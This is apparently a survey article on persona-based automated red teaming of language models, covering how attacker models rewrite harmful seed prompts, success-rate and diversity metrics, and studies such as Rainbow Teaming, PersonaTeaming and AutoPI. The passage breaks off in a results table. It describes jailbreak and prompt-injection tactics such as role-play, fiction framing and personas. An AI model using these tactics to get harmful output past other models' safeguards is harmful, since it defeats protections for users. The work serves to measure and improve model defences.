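# Persona-based red teaming: using simulated attacker identities to widen the range of attack prompts

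## What persona-based red teaming is and why it was tried

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. With language models, testers write inputs that might draw out harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted behaviour, so that developers can measure or repair the weakness. Practitioners now use the term broadly. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), a guide from a software-security foundation, covers models, applications, multimodal interfaces and AI agents. Persona-based red teaming is a narrower practice in which one language model writes prompts that try to make another behave harmfully. The tester's instructions describe a particular person, perhaps a doctor or a criminal, and the first model writes as that person. Researchers have tried this since 2025, mainly because automated attackers tend to reuse a few tactics without such instructions.

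### How an automated attack works

An automated attack starts from a seed prompt, which is a plain harmful request, such as one for a fake news story. An attacker model (some papers call it the mutator) rewrites the seed into something that might get past the defences of the target model, the model being tested. A judge model then classifies the target's answer as harmful or harmless. Many attack systems feed that result back to the attacker model, which revises its prompt and tries again, so one seed can lead to dozens of attempts.

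Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR). Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 evaluated harm with an ASR, while only 11 evaluated how varied the attacks were. They define ASR as the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Other papers use the term for the share of goals (the harmful things the attacker wants) for which at least one attempt worked.

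The per-goal and per-attempt success rates can differ widely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then n attempts reach the goal with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5% and 60 attempts, that is about 95%. Real attempts at one goal are not independent, but published figures show the same gap. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attacker model, given assigned tactics as well as personas, succeeded on 97% of goals, although only about 6.5% of its candidate prompts worked on the same target. The per-goal rate estimates whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed, and the per-attempt rate estimates how often a single prompt works, so comparing one paper's per-goal figure with another's per-attempt figure is meaningless. Some papers also report the prompt yield, the average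 number of successful prompts found per goal.

The measured success rate also depends on the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model, all produced under one attack method. Depending on judge and model, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator, whose labels served as a reference, put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the human had marked as successes. Judges even differed on whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was the weaker model. This matters for personas in particular because a persona changes the tone and setting of a prompt, and probably those of the answer too. A judge that is sensitive to tone could then record a difference in success when only the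 style differs.

### What a persona contains

A persona is a written description of a person. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) includes one of Kimi M., a 27-year-old Japanese yoga instructor in Pittsburgh. She has liberal views, no religion, total wealth of $20,000 to $40,000, and a background in computer science and psychology. She speaks calmly, often refers to mindfulness and balance, and may distrust mainstream medicine. She uses AI to plan classes and research health questions.

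The attacker model receives this description together with a seed prompt and an instruction to rewrite the seed as this person would think and communicate. For example, the seed "How can I fall asleep faster?" might become a question about breathing exercises for evening students who lie awake after class. The rewrite keeps the request and adds a setting and a reason for asking that the tester did not have to specify. Deng and colleagues also wrote personas of expert attackers, with less detail about daily life and more about motives and skills. A tester can write a persona once and use it throughout (a fixed persona) or have a model produce new ones during the run to suit each seed (a generated persona).

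In persona-based red teaming, the attacker model receives a description of a person, such as a nurse, and writes a prompt for the target model. The target sees only that prompt, which may or may not mention nursing. Two other uses of identity can be confused with it but are not persona-based red teaming. The first is a stated identity, where a tester puts "I am a nurse" at the start of a question, with no attacker model needed, to test how the target treats a claim about its user. The second is role-play by the target, where the prompt tells the target to answer as a nurse. Role-play is a familiar attack tactic, and attackers without personas also use it heavily.

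Morasso and colleagues had to write part of this distinction into the instructions for the model that sorted their attacks by tactic. Under those instructions, a prompt that runs "As someone… I am…" only supplies context, and it counts as role-play only if it tells the target to take on a character. In practice the categories overlap. An attacker model writing as a nurse may well open with "I am a nurse", and if the prompt works, the persona may have helped only by producing that sentence. A tester would have to add the same sentence to an ordinary prompt and compare the results to find out.

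### What testers want from personas

Testers have hoped that personas would make attacks succeed more often, vary more, and resemble what actual users write more closely. Papers tend to present these aims together, but a method can achieve one without the others.

An attacker that has found one weakness can keep reusing it with small changes of wording, which produces a high success rate but nearly identical prompts. Any search that rewards only success encourages this. A fixed persona can add to the problem because every prompt draws on the same background and vocabulary. Deng and colleagues found roughly this pattern: fixed personas of expert attackers raised the success rate without raising variety, while generated personas of everyday users increased variety more than success.

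Varied prompts are easy to produce if they don't have to work. A model can phrase a request in a thousand ways, and the target can refuse every one. Varied wording also doesn't guarantee varied tactics, since a student and a retiree may make the same appeal in different words.

Realism can also conflict with effectiveness and variety. Some very effective attacks look like nothing a person would type. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) noted in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that adversarial inputs found by optimisation often seem arbitrary and unintelligible to humans. A real user with bad intentions may just ask bluntly, and a well-defended model will refuse, so a realistic set of prompts can have a low success rate. Real users also repeat one another a great deal, so a faithful sample would contain many near-duplicates that a tester looking for new weaknesses would rather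 discard.

Which aim should take priority depends on the purpose of the test. A practitioner whom Deng and colleagues interviewed distinguished finding "vulnerabilities to intentional attacks" from finding what can go wrong in everyday use. An implausible prompt that works is a discovery when testing for intentional attacks, but nearly irrelevant when testing for problems in everyday use.

### How the idea arose

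People wrote attacks before models did. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. The instructions gave a few example topics but otherwise left the approach to the workers, so their attacks could draw on anything they knew or had lived through.

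Persona-based red teaming assumes that people's backgrounds influence the strategies they choose and the harms they uncover, as research in human-computer interaction suggests. Ganguli and colleagues could not confirm this with their 2022 data because they collected the attacks anonymously and so could not relate them to the demographic survey that 115 of the workers completed. They did find that about 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, which suggests that even a large human team may bring fewer points of view than its size implies.

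Human red teaming is also slow and expensive, and it exposes people to a lot of unpleasant material. Earlier in 2022, Ethan Perez and others had used a language model as the attacker instead. According to Ganguli and colleagues, that method built on an existing set of human conversations with chatbots and uncovered, among other things, groups of people whom the target discussed offensively and leaks of private training data. The approach scaled, but two years later Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues described in *Rainbow Teaming* a steep trade-off between the diversity of such attacks and their success rate.

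Rainbow Teaming, published in 2024, built variety into the search itself. The method uses a grid with ten categories of harm (such as fraud and self-harm) along one side and ten attack styles (such as misspelling and role-play) along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. In every round, the system draws a stored prompt at random and picks a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The attacker model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the harm and once to fit the style, and a filter drops results that are too similar to the original. A judge then compares the target model's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the cell's current prompt, and the system keeps whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

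After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% did so from two other models of the period. These success rates have a different denominator from the earlier ones because the grid keeps only winning prompts, so they don't measure the success rate across all the prompts tried.

None of the grid's dimensions describes the attacker. Some of the published prompts are written in the voice of a particular person, a seasoned drug counsellor in one case, but nobody had decided which people should appear or checked who was missing. Samvelyan and colleagues fix the target cell before the attacker model starts writing, partly because the model could otherwise neglect entire categories. A model that picks its own personas could likewise leave out entire kinds of people.

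Meanwhile, benchmark builders had begun to sort prompts by type of user. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a preliminary test set from an industry and academic consortium. It defines three users: a typical adult, a malicious user and a vulnerable user at risk of self-harm. The malicious and vulnerable users ask basic questions and don't know how to get around a model's safeguards. Human experts wrote 725 sentence fragments (245 for the typical user, 425 for the malicious user and 55 for the vulnerable user), and templates turned these into 43,090 prompts. All three users share the same templates, so they ask about different things in nearly the same wording. Vidgen and colleagues conceded that the match with real-world prompts could be quite low, since they had no reliable data on actual harms.

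*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, describes 24,000 prompts across 12 hazard categories. It drops the typical user and divides malicious or vulnerable users by how much they know instead of what they want. The "naive" user asks directly, while the "knowledgeable" user understands enough about AI safety to supply a misleading context. Neither type represents an expert who adapts an attack to the target's replies, a gap that Ghosh and colleagues left for later versions. In both benchmarks, a persona is a category of prompts rather than a character that an attacker model adopts while it searches for weaknesses.

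Persona-based red teaming combined these two lines of work, taking automated search from one and attention to users from the other. Deng and colleagues argue that a grid lists its dimensions in advance, whereas a short description of a person leaves the attacker model to supply the tone, motive, circumstances and pretext. This freedom is the method's appeal but also its weakness, because the model fills in those details from its own associations with yoga instructors or political strategists, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be fairly stereotypical.

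### What kinds of evidence exist

Several kinds of research help show whether personas do what their proponents hope, but they are not interchangeable. Work on measurement comes first, because different formulas for variety can rank the same two sets of prompts differently. Experiments on attack generation then add or remove the persona while keeping the seed prompts, target and judge constant. They are the best source on whether personas raise success or variety, but a poor source on realism because they involve no real users.

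Tests that change only the user's stated identity use no attacker model. They show how a target's answer changes when the same question comes from a self-described nurse or teenager, which may help explain why some persona-written prompts work. Audits with simulated patients extend the test to conversations of many turns, with a language model playing the user. These can reveal gradual harm that a single prompt would miss, including harm to users who are not attempting an attack.

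A claim that simulated attackers resemble real ones has little support unless they have been compared with human red teamers, logs of real users or records of actual misuse. Researchers can also audit the personas themselves to see which people the generating model describes, which it leaves out, and how far its descriptions follow stereotypes. These audits do not require a target model. A high attack success rate cannot replace them, because an attacker can break a target repeatedly while imitating a very narrow range of people.

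## How the variety of attack prompts is measured

Whether personas make attacks more varied depends on how the tester measures variety. Some measures compare the wording of prompts, some compare their meaning, and some count the tactics they use. Personas affect each measure differently.

### Why attackers settle on a few tactics

Repetition is easiest to see in attackers that learn from their own results. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attacker models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one harmful goal, a judge scores the results, and training makes prompts that score above the group's average more likely. Their strongest attacker succeeded on about 90% of goals in conversations of up to five turns, but it drifted towards a few framings.

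The way the method calculates rewards helps explain why the attacker's prompts become less varied. In its simplest version, a prompt earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the training program subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose 2 of 16 prompts work, and both present the request as fiction. Each then receives about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the update favours fiction over everything else the attacker tried. A tactic that failed because of one clumsy sentence is discouraged as much as one that had no chance of working. The next group contains more fiction, so the attacker has fewer chances to discover other tactics that work. Once every prompt in a group succeeds, all the values are zero, and the reward gives the attacker no incentive to try anything else.

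In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce and measure the effect. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker received two training updates and the target received one. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and its instructions contained no descriptions or examples of tactics. Three runs produced 110,592 attacks in total.

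After each update the attacker also wrote eight prompts for each of 26 requests that Tava had kept out of training. For request b after update u, let d_b(u) be the average distance in meaning between all pairs of valid prompts. Tava's measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), compares the total with that of the untrained attacker:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread. Tava decided in advance to call the attacker narrower only if ADR and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 while attacks still worked. All three runs met that test after the last round, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attempt succeeded rose from 4% to 85% in one run, and from zero to 58% and 77% in the other two.

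The decline was very uneven. In one run ADR rose to 1.41 after a single update, and in another it reached 1.66 after two. A tester who stopped at either point would have concluded that training makes attackers more varied. ADR did not stay clearly below 0.75 until about the twentieth update.

An automatic labeller also sorted the successful attacks into seven tactics. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% to 16%.

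Some of the measured loss of variety comes from prompt length. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer prompts already sat closer together in Tava's measure before any training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, ADR ended at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals around those figures reach above 0.75 but stay below 1, so a smaller decline remains. The same bias could affect persona experiments, because a persona usually adds a sentence or two of background to the prompt. The study had no comparison attacker with a different reward, and Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results. The results therefore show that variety fell as success rose, but not how much of the fall the reward caused.

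Two of Tava's runs also show why the choice of measure matters. Their final ADRs were almost the same, 0.64 and 0.62, so a tester who looked only at distances in meaning would have called the two attackers equally narrow. But hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in the first run and only 32% in the second, where three other tactics each accounted for between 17% and 30%.

Making the attacker's word choice more random doesn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques for this. One raised variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept word choice unpredictable while the dominant tactic stayed the same. An attacker can tell the same sort of story in many different words. They concluded that a solution probably needs a signal about strategies, and suggested, but did not try, training the attacker under several different sets of instructions. Personas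 are one way to vary the instructions, although the persona methods described so far involve no training.

Attackers that search without training also narrow their range of attacks. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent reads. A version that only refined promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only looked for new attacks succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The first version ranks higher by success rate per test, even though it missed most of the vulnerabilities the second one found.

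Variety matters for defence because developers train models on the attacks that red teamers find. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of prompt injection, cites a case in which developers added machine-written attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training. The success rate of a family of attacks the model had not seen in training then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Measuring wording

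The most common wording measure, Self-BLEU, adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU checks how many of a sentence's words or word sequences also occur in a reference sentence, and Self-BLEU uses the other prompts in the set as references. Both of the persona methods in the previous section use single words. If c_i(w) is the number of times word w occurs in prompt i, the overlap of prompt i with prompt j is

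overlap(i, j) = Σ min(c_i(w), c_j(w)) / Σ c_i(w)

where both sums run over the words of prompt i. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, the earlier paper on that method, compare prompts in pairs and report a diversity score of 1 − Self-BLEU, so that higher means more varied. A set of identical prompts scores 0 and a set with no words in common scores 1.

Comparing single words ignores word order and synonyms, so "The nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" count as identical, while "physician" and "doctor" count as entirely different. Implementations also vary. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that treats earlier prompts together as the reference. Every added reference gives a word another chance to match, so a larger set tends to look more repetitive under that version even if the attacker's habits haven't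 changed.

Distinct-2, another measure of wording, is the share of two-word sequences in the set that are unique. It can rank attackers differently from Self-BLEU. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, scored several attackers on both. CALM, which rewards the attacker for curiosity, had a Self-BLEU of 0.232, against 0.403 for a gradient-based method, so CALM was more varied on that measure. On Distinct-2, the gradient-based method was more varied, scoring 0.650 against CALM's 0.444.

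Lee and Lee fold variety and harm into one number, the harmonic mean of 1 − Self-BLEU and the toxicity of the target's answers:

HM = 2 / (1/(1 − Self-BLEU) + 1/toxicity)

The harmonic mean is low if either component is low, so an attacker can't make up for useless prompts by varying the wording. It has every weakness of Self-BLEU, and readers need to see both components to know why a method scored well.

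### Measuring meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to receive similar vectors. For vectors x and y, the usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Tava's ADR uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity.

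Morasso and colleagues count two prompts as different if their similarity is below 0.75, a cut-off they took from earlier work. However, the same score can mean different things in different embedding models. Tava used another model and found that the untrained attacker's prompts for the same request had an average similarity of about 0.77, so the average pair would have failed the 0.75 test even before training narrowed the prompts. Tava counted pairs above 0.95 as near-duplicates. Their share rose from less than 5% of pairs to between 13% and 21% by the end of training, so a filter for near-duplicates would have let most of the narrowed set through.

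An average below the cut-off can also mislead. Take ten prompts made of five copies of one text and five copies of another, and let the two texts have a similarity of 0.4. Of the 45 pairs, 20 score 1 and 25 score 0.4, which gives an average of 0.67. The set passes the test although it contains only two prompts. The Vendi score, which Damianakis and Psounis report alongside average distance, catches this. For k prompts it starts from the k-by-k table of their similarities, divides every entry by k, and takes the eigenvalues λ of the result:

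Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score can be read as the effective number of different prompts in a set. For k texts, it ranges from 1 when they are all identical to k when their vectors are at right angles to one another. The ten prompts above score 1.8.

The choice of prompts to compare matters as much as the formula. If a tester pools prompts about fraud with prompts about weapons, the variety of the goals will be counted as variety in the attacks. Morasso and colleagues avoid this by comparing only prompts written for the same goal, as does Tava. Damianakis and Psounis replace the goal and the names in it with placeholders before computing any distances.

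Deng and colleagues take another route and compare the changes that made prompts succeed. They call each change an attack embedding. Let E(s_i) be the vector of a successful prompt, E(f_i) that of the failed prompt nearest to it, and E(q_i) that of the seed prompt it came from. The two versions are

a_i = E(s_i) − E(f_i) for Distance_Nearest

a_i = E(s_i) − E(q_i) for Distance_Seed

and for n successful prompts the score is the average straight-line distance between all pairs of these vectors:

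Distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ ‖a_i − a_j‖, summed over pairs with i < j

Distance_Nearest is meant to isolate the small difference that turned a refusal into a harmful answer. If two prompts share a topic and most of their words, subtraction removes what they share and leaves the part that presumably mattered. But the result depends on which failed prompts are available. An attacker that rarely fails leaves few to choose from, so the nearest one may be far away, making the vectors long for reasons unrelated to variety.

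Distance_Seed has a more serious flaw. It measures how differently the attacker alters its seeds, which indicates little about how different the finished prompts are. If an attacker rewrites every seed into the same successful prompt, the term E(s_i) is the same throughout and cancels when two vectors are subtracted, leaving only the distance between the seeds. The attacker's score then depends entirely on the variety of the seeds, even though it has collapsed to a single prompt. Conversely, an attacker that returns varied seeds unchanged scores zero.

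When Deng and colleagues used a single expert persona throughout, the wording score fell but Distance_Seed stayed level. They took the level Distance_Seed as a sign that the attacks were still distinct. That may be right, but prompts that converge on one character could produce the same two scores.

### Measuring tactics

Counting tactics requires a list of them and a way to assign each successful prompt to an entry. The simplest summary is coverage, the share of entries with at least one successful prompt. Wang and colleagues argue for this approach because word overlap and embedding distance may not reflect differences in how attacks work. Their list is a grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 attack styles, with 154 cells in all. They count a cell as covered once any prompt falls in it, however mild the target's answer. They also report the QD-Score, which adds up the harmfulness scores of the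 best prompt in each filled cell. Damianakis and Psounis count an entry only if an attack in it succeeded, and the rest of this discussion uses coverage in that sense.

Coverage counts a tactic that worked once the same as one that worked a thousand times. Other measures capture how evenly the successes are spread across tactics. Let K be the number of tactics on the list, N the number of successes, n_k the number of successes that used tactic k, and p_k = n_k/N that tactic's share of the successes.

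The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random, with replacement, use different tactics:

D = 1 − Σ p_k²

Normalised Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess the tactic of a random success, as a fraction of the maximum for a list of that length (a tactic with no successes contributes zero):

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

The chi-square statistic measures the gap between the observed counts and a perfectly even spread, so here a lower value means more variety:

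χ² = Σ (n_k − N/K)² / (N/K)

Suppose two attackers each have ten successful attacks, sorted into five tactics. Set A has counts of 8, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and set B has 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. For set A, the squared shares add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, so the Gini-Simpson index is 0.34. The entropy is 0.64, and dividing it by ln 5 (about 1.61) gives a normalised entropy of 0.40. An even spread would put two successes in each tactic, so chi-square is (36 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/2 = 23. The table also gives results for set B, for both sets with every count doubled, and for two other sets.

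| Set | Successes per tactic | Coverage | Gini-Simpson | Normalised entropy | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 23 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1 |
| A doubled | 16, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 46 |
| B doubled | 6, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2 |
| C | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 15 |
| D | 7, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 16 |

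B is more varied than A on all four measures. Doubling every count doubles chi-square but leaves the mix of tactics, the Gini-Simpson index and the entropy unchanged. Of two attackers with the same mix of tactics, the one with more successes will therefore look more lopsided on chi-square. Chi-square can be rewritten as χ² = N × (K(1 − D) − 1), so for a fixed list of tactics and a fixed number of successes, it ranks attackers exactly as the Gini-Simpson index does, and reporting both adds no information.

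Dividing chi-square by N removes this growth, and Morasso and colleagues appear to have done the equivalent by applying the formula to shares instead of raw counts. They report averages of 6.38 without personas and tactic cards and 1.87 with them. Role-play alone usually made up 30% to 50% of the prompts in the second group. With several hundred prompts distributed that unevenly, raw counts would have given a far larger figure.

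The Gini-Simpson index and entropy rank sets C and D differently. Set C uses two tactics equally, while D uses four but relies on one of them for most of its successes. Gini-Simpson scores C slightly higher because squaring the shares gives most weight to the dominant tactic. Entropy scores D much higher because it gives more weight to rare tactics. He and colleagues report both for this reason. Testers would look at Gini-Simpson if they fear that one tactic is using up the whole budget, and at entropy if they want to know whether unusual weaknesses turned up.

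Small samples cause trouble for both. Even a perfectly balanced attacker will produce an uneven set of ten successes by chance. With five tactics its true Gini-Simpson index is 0.80, but samples of ten will average 0.72. He and colleagues give a corrected version, which draws the two successes without replacement:

D corrected = 1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The list of tactics also affects the scores. If the tester added five more tactics that neither attacker used, set A's coverage would fall from 60% to 30% and its normalised entropy from 0.40 to 0.28, while its Gini-Simpson index would stay at 0.34. Coverage and normalised entropy are therefore not comparable between papers that use different lists.

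An attacker can also be varied on one list of categories and narrow on another. In tests by He and colleagues, a small Gemini model and a larger one used almost equally varied injection methods, with normalised entropies of 0.77 and 0.78. But the kinds of damage they caused were much less varied for the small model (0.59) than for the larger one (0.90), a difference that a paper reporting only methods would have missed.

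A language model usually assigns the labels. Tava's labeller gives each attack the single description nearest to it in meaning, even if the attack combines several tactics. Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels per attack and compare pairs of attacks by Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of the pair's combined tactics that only one of the two attacks uses. It is 0 if the attacks use the same tactics and 1 if they have none in common.

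### What a persona does to each measure

Take a harmless request, how to remove red wine from a carpet, and let three personas ask it.

- A nurse: "I'm just off a night shift on the ward and I've tipped merlot over my cream rug. What lifts it?"
- A student: "landlord inspects friday and theres red wine all over the carpet, how do i get it out"
- A widower: "My late wife chose this carpet, and now claret has marked it. Which cleaner would you recommend?"

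The three prompts share almost no words beyond "and" and "it", and each uses a different name for the wine. Their single-word overlap, averaged over all pairs, is 0.19, so the diversity score is 0.81. Yet every prompt mentions a personal difficulty and then asks directly, so a filter trained to discount sad stories would catch all three. Because they all count as one tactic, their Gini-Simpson index is zero.

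Now let the nurse ask three times.

- "I'm a nurse on nights with red wine on the carpet. How do I get it out?"
- "I'm a nurse on nights. Write a story where a nurse gets red wine out of the carpet."
- "I'm a nurse on nights with red wine on the carpet. Put the cleaning steps in a table."

The overlap is now 0.59 and the diversity score is 0.41, about half the earlier figure, because the persona repeats its introduction in each prompt. The wording measure does not capture the differences in approach. The first prompt asks a plain question, the second asks for fiction and the third changes the format of the answer. If the request were harmful, a target might well refuse one and comply with another.

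The embeddings of all six prompts would probably be fairly close together, since the prompts concern the same stain. The distances between them would depend on whether the embedding model was more sensitive to the speaker or to the form of the request. Damianakis and Psounis try to control this by instructing their main embedding model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic.

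So a change in the diversity score after a tester adds personas is hard to interpret on its own. The score can rise because many personas have different vocabularies, or fall because a single persona keeps introducing herself. Neither change is evidence that the attacker found a new way past the target's defences.

### Comparing attackers fairly

An attacker that succeeds more often has more chances to reach a rare tactic, so its coverage will tend to be higher even if it is no more inventive. Damianakis and Psounis correct for this by comparing attackers at the same number of successes. They draw random subsets of that size from each attacker's successes, count the distinct tactics in every subset, and average. For subsets of size m, the average over all possible draws is

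expected tactics = Σ [1 − C(N − n_k, m) / C(N, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the probability that at least one of the m draws uses tactic k.

In the worked example, an attacker with set B's habits would show 3.2 tactics on average after four successes, compared with 1.8 for set A when it is also cut to four. Comparing the same attacker with all ten of set A's successes would hide most of this difference, because the full set shows 3 tactics.

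Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, an attack system that works through a published list of prompt-injection techniques, writes an attack for each, and then reworks the failures. On the main benchmark, its successful attacks covered 31 of 34 techniques, against 22 for the best of three rival systems. The correction narrowed this lead considerably. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques and the rival covered 20.4.

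Comparing equal numbers of successful attacks doesn't remove every distortion. On a second benchmark, with eight successes each, AutoPI covered 8.8 techniques and the same rival covered 16.9. The rival used about five techniques per attack and AutoPI fewer than two, so the rival's eight attacks had many more labels. AutoPI's attacks were, however, less alike by Jaccard distance (0.90 against 0.75), though attacks with few labels have fewer chances to overlap. A persona-written prompt that combines a profession, a sad story and a request for fiction would likewise raise the technique count because it would receive several labels.

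Another problem is using the same list to generate attacks and to score them. AutoPI instructs its attacker to write an attack of every type on its list, so high coverage of that list might only show that the attacker followed instructions. Damianakis and Psounis kept the list but used three separate calls to a language model to label every successful attack from its text alone, without revealing which system wrote it or which technique it was supposed to use. A label needed two votes. Of the attacks that succeeded during AutoPI's pass through the list, 73% received the specific label they were written for, so the intended techniques and the assigned labels differed often enough to matter.

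They also measured embedding distance, which doesn't rely on a list of techniques, and here the evidence for AutoPI was weaker. Under one embedding model, its attacks were about as varied as those of the best rival, and under a second, the rival's were more varied. AutoPI led under both models only on the tasks that a standard fixed attack had failed to break. Embedding distance is an imperfect measure, since an attacker can inflate it by changing capitalisation or adding an irrelevant opening. Still, AutoPI's lead in coverage seems to depend partly on which list of techniques was used.

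Other studies have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reward their attackers for filling cells of the grid, then compare their cell counts with those of methods never trained on it. Lee and Lee include 1 − Self-BLEU in the reward for the first stage of training and later cite a very low Self-BLEU as evidence of variety. Both results are correct, but they mainly show that the attackers learned what their training rewarded.

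The problem also affects the persona work. Morasso and colleagues put strategy cards, short descriptions of tactics, into the attacker's instructions and gave the same cards to the model that later sorted the successful prompts by tactic. The method they compared against received only two fixed examples. It appeared to rely more on role-play, and this difference may be real, but confirming it would require sorting the prompts with a list of tactics other than the cards.

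## Experiments that write or rewrite attack prompts through a persona

PersonaTeaming and AutoRed both have an attacker model write as a particular person. PersonaTeaming rewrites existing harmful requests within an established search method, while AutoRed gives the attacker a persona but no request to start from. Both report attacks that succeed more often and vary more than those of rival methods, but it is less clear how much of this is due to the personas.

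### The search that PersonaTeaming builds on

Rainbow Teaming, the 2024 method described earlier, keeps one best prompt for each combination of harm and attack style. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the ten-by-ten grid and the cycle of rewriting, filtering and judging, but lets each cell hold any number of prompts. The program picks the target cell at random instead of favouring cells with weak prompts, and the attacker model writes a batch of rewrites for it. The judge model estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe instead of comparing a new answer with an old one. Every rewrite that scores above 0.6 joins the cell and may become the starting point of a later round. The program draws equally from all stored prompts, so a cell that fills up quickly supplies more of the later starting points.

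Against Ministral 8B, a small open model, the method stored about 10,400 prompts per run, compared with the 100 that the older grid can hold. The diversity score stayed at about 0.84, but Dang and colleagues calculated it from one prompt per cell, so it covers only 100 of the stored prompts.

RainbowPlus also reports two kinds of ASR. On one set of seed prompts, its best stored prompts worked against Ministral 95.6% of the time, not counting the prompts the search discarded. In a separate test on 400 harmful requests, it found a working prompt for an average of 81.1% of requests across twelve models, but for only 29% with GPT-4o mini and 6% with GPT-4.1 nano. PersonaTeaming's figures look much lower than these because it divides successes by all attempts.

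Both Samvelyan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues name the predefined lists of harms and styles as a limitation of their grids.

### How PersonaTeaming chooses a persona

PersonaTeaming keeps the search and adds a persona to the attacker's instructions, so each rewrite has to suit a harm, an attack style and a persona. Deng and colleagues wrote four fixed personas by hand. Two are expert attackers: a political strategist in Washington skilled at manipulation and targeted misinformation, and a "historical revisionist", a Moscow historian who uses historical context to justify controversial views. The other two are everyday users: a stay-at-home mother of two in Austin, Texas, and the yoga instructor from Pittsburgh.

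The alternative is a generator that looks for a persona to suit each prompt. It asks a model to write a new persona, either an expert or an everyday user. The judge model then scores the new and current personas from 0 (unsuitable for rewriting this prompt) to 1 (perfectly suitable), based on their background, behaviour and skills, and on whether they would bring an unusual angle. The generator keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie. According to Deng and colleagues, this rule keeps a long run from settling on a single high-scoring persona.

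The comparison probably favors the new persona even without the tie rule, because the generator writes it for that round's prompt, whereas the current persona was usually written for an earlier one. The 2025 run produced 200 distinct expert personas in 200 rounds, which suggests that the current persona was seldom kept.

The score is also only a prediction, because the judge gives it before the target has answered anything. The system keeps prompts that work, but it keeps personas based on their predicted success and doesn't count their prompts' actual successes in later rounds. Neither PersonaTeaming paper checks whether personas with higher scores led to more successful attacks.

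The expert generator asks for someone effective at producing "harmful variations" of the prompt, while the user generator asks for someone effective at producing "interesting variations". Any difference in success between generated experts and generated users could therefore come partly from this difference in wording. Both generators are also given handwritten personas as examples, which Deng and colleagues warn may influence what the model writes.

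### Results against GPT-4o

In the September 2025 test, GPT-4o was the attacker, the target and the judge. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of ten rewrites, or about 2,000 attack prompts. All conditions started from the same selection of up to 150 seed prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table gives the ASR per attempt, the share of rounds with at least one success, and the wording-based diversity score.

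| Method | ASR per attempt | Rounds with a success | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| With political strategist | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
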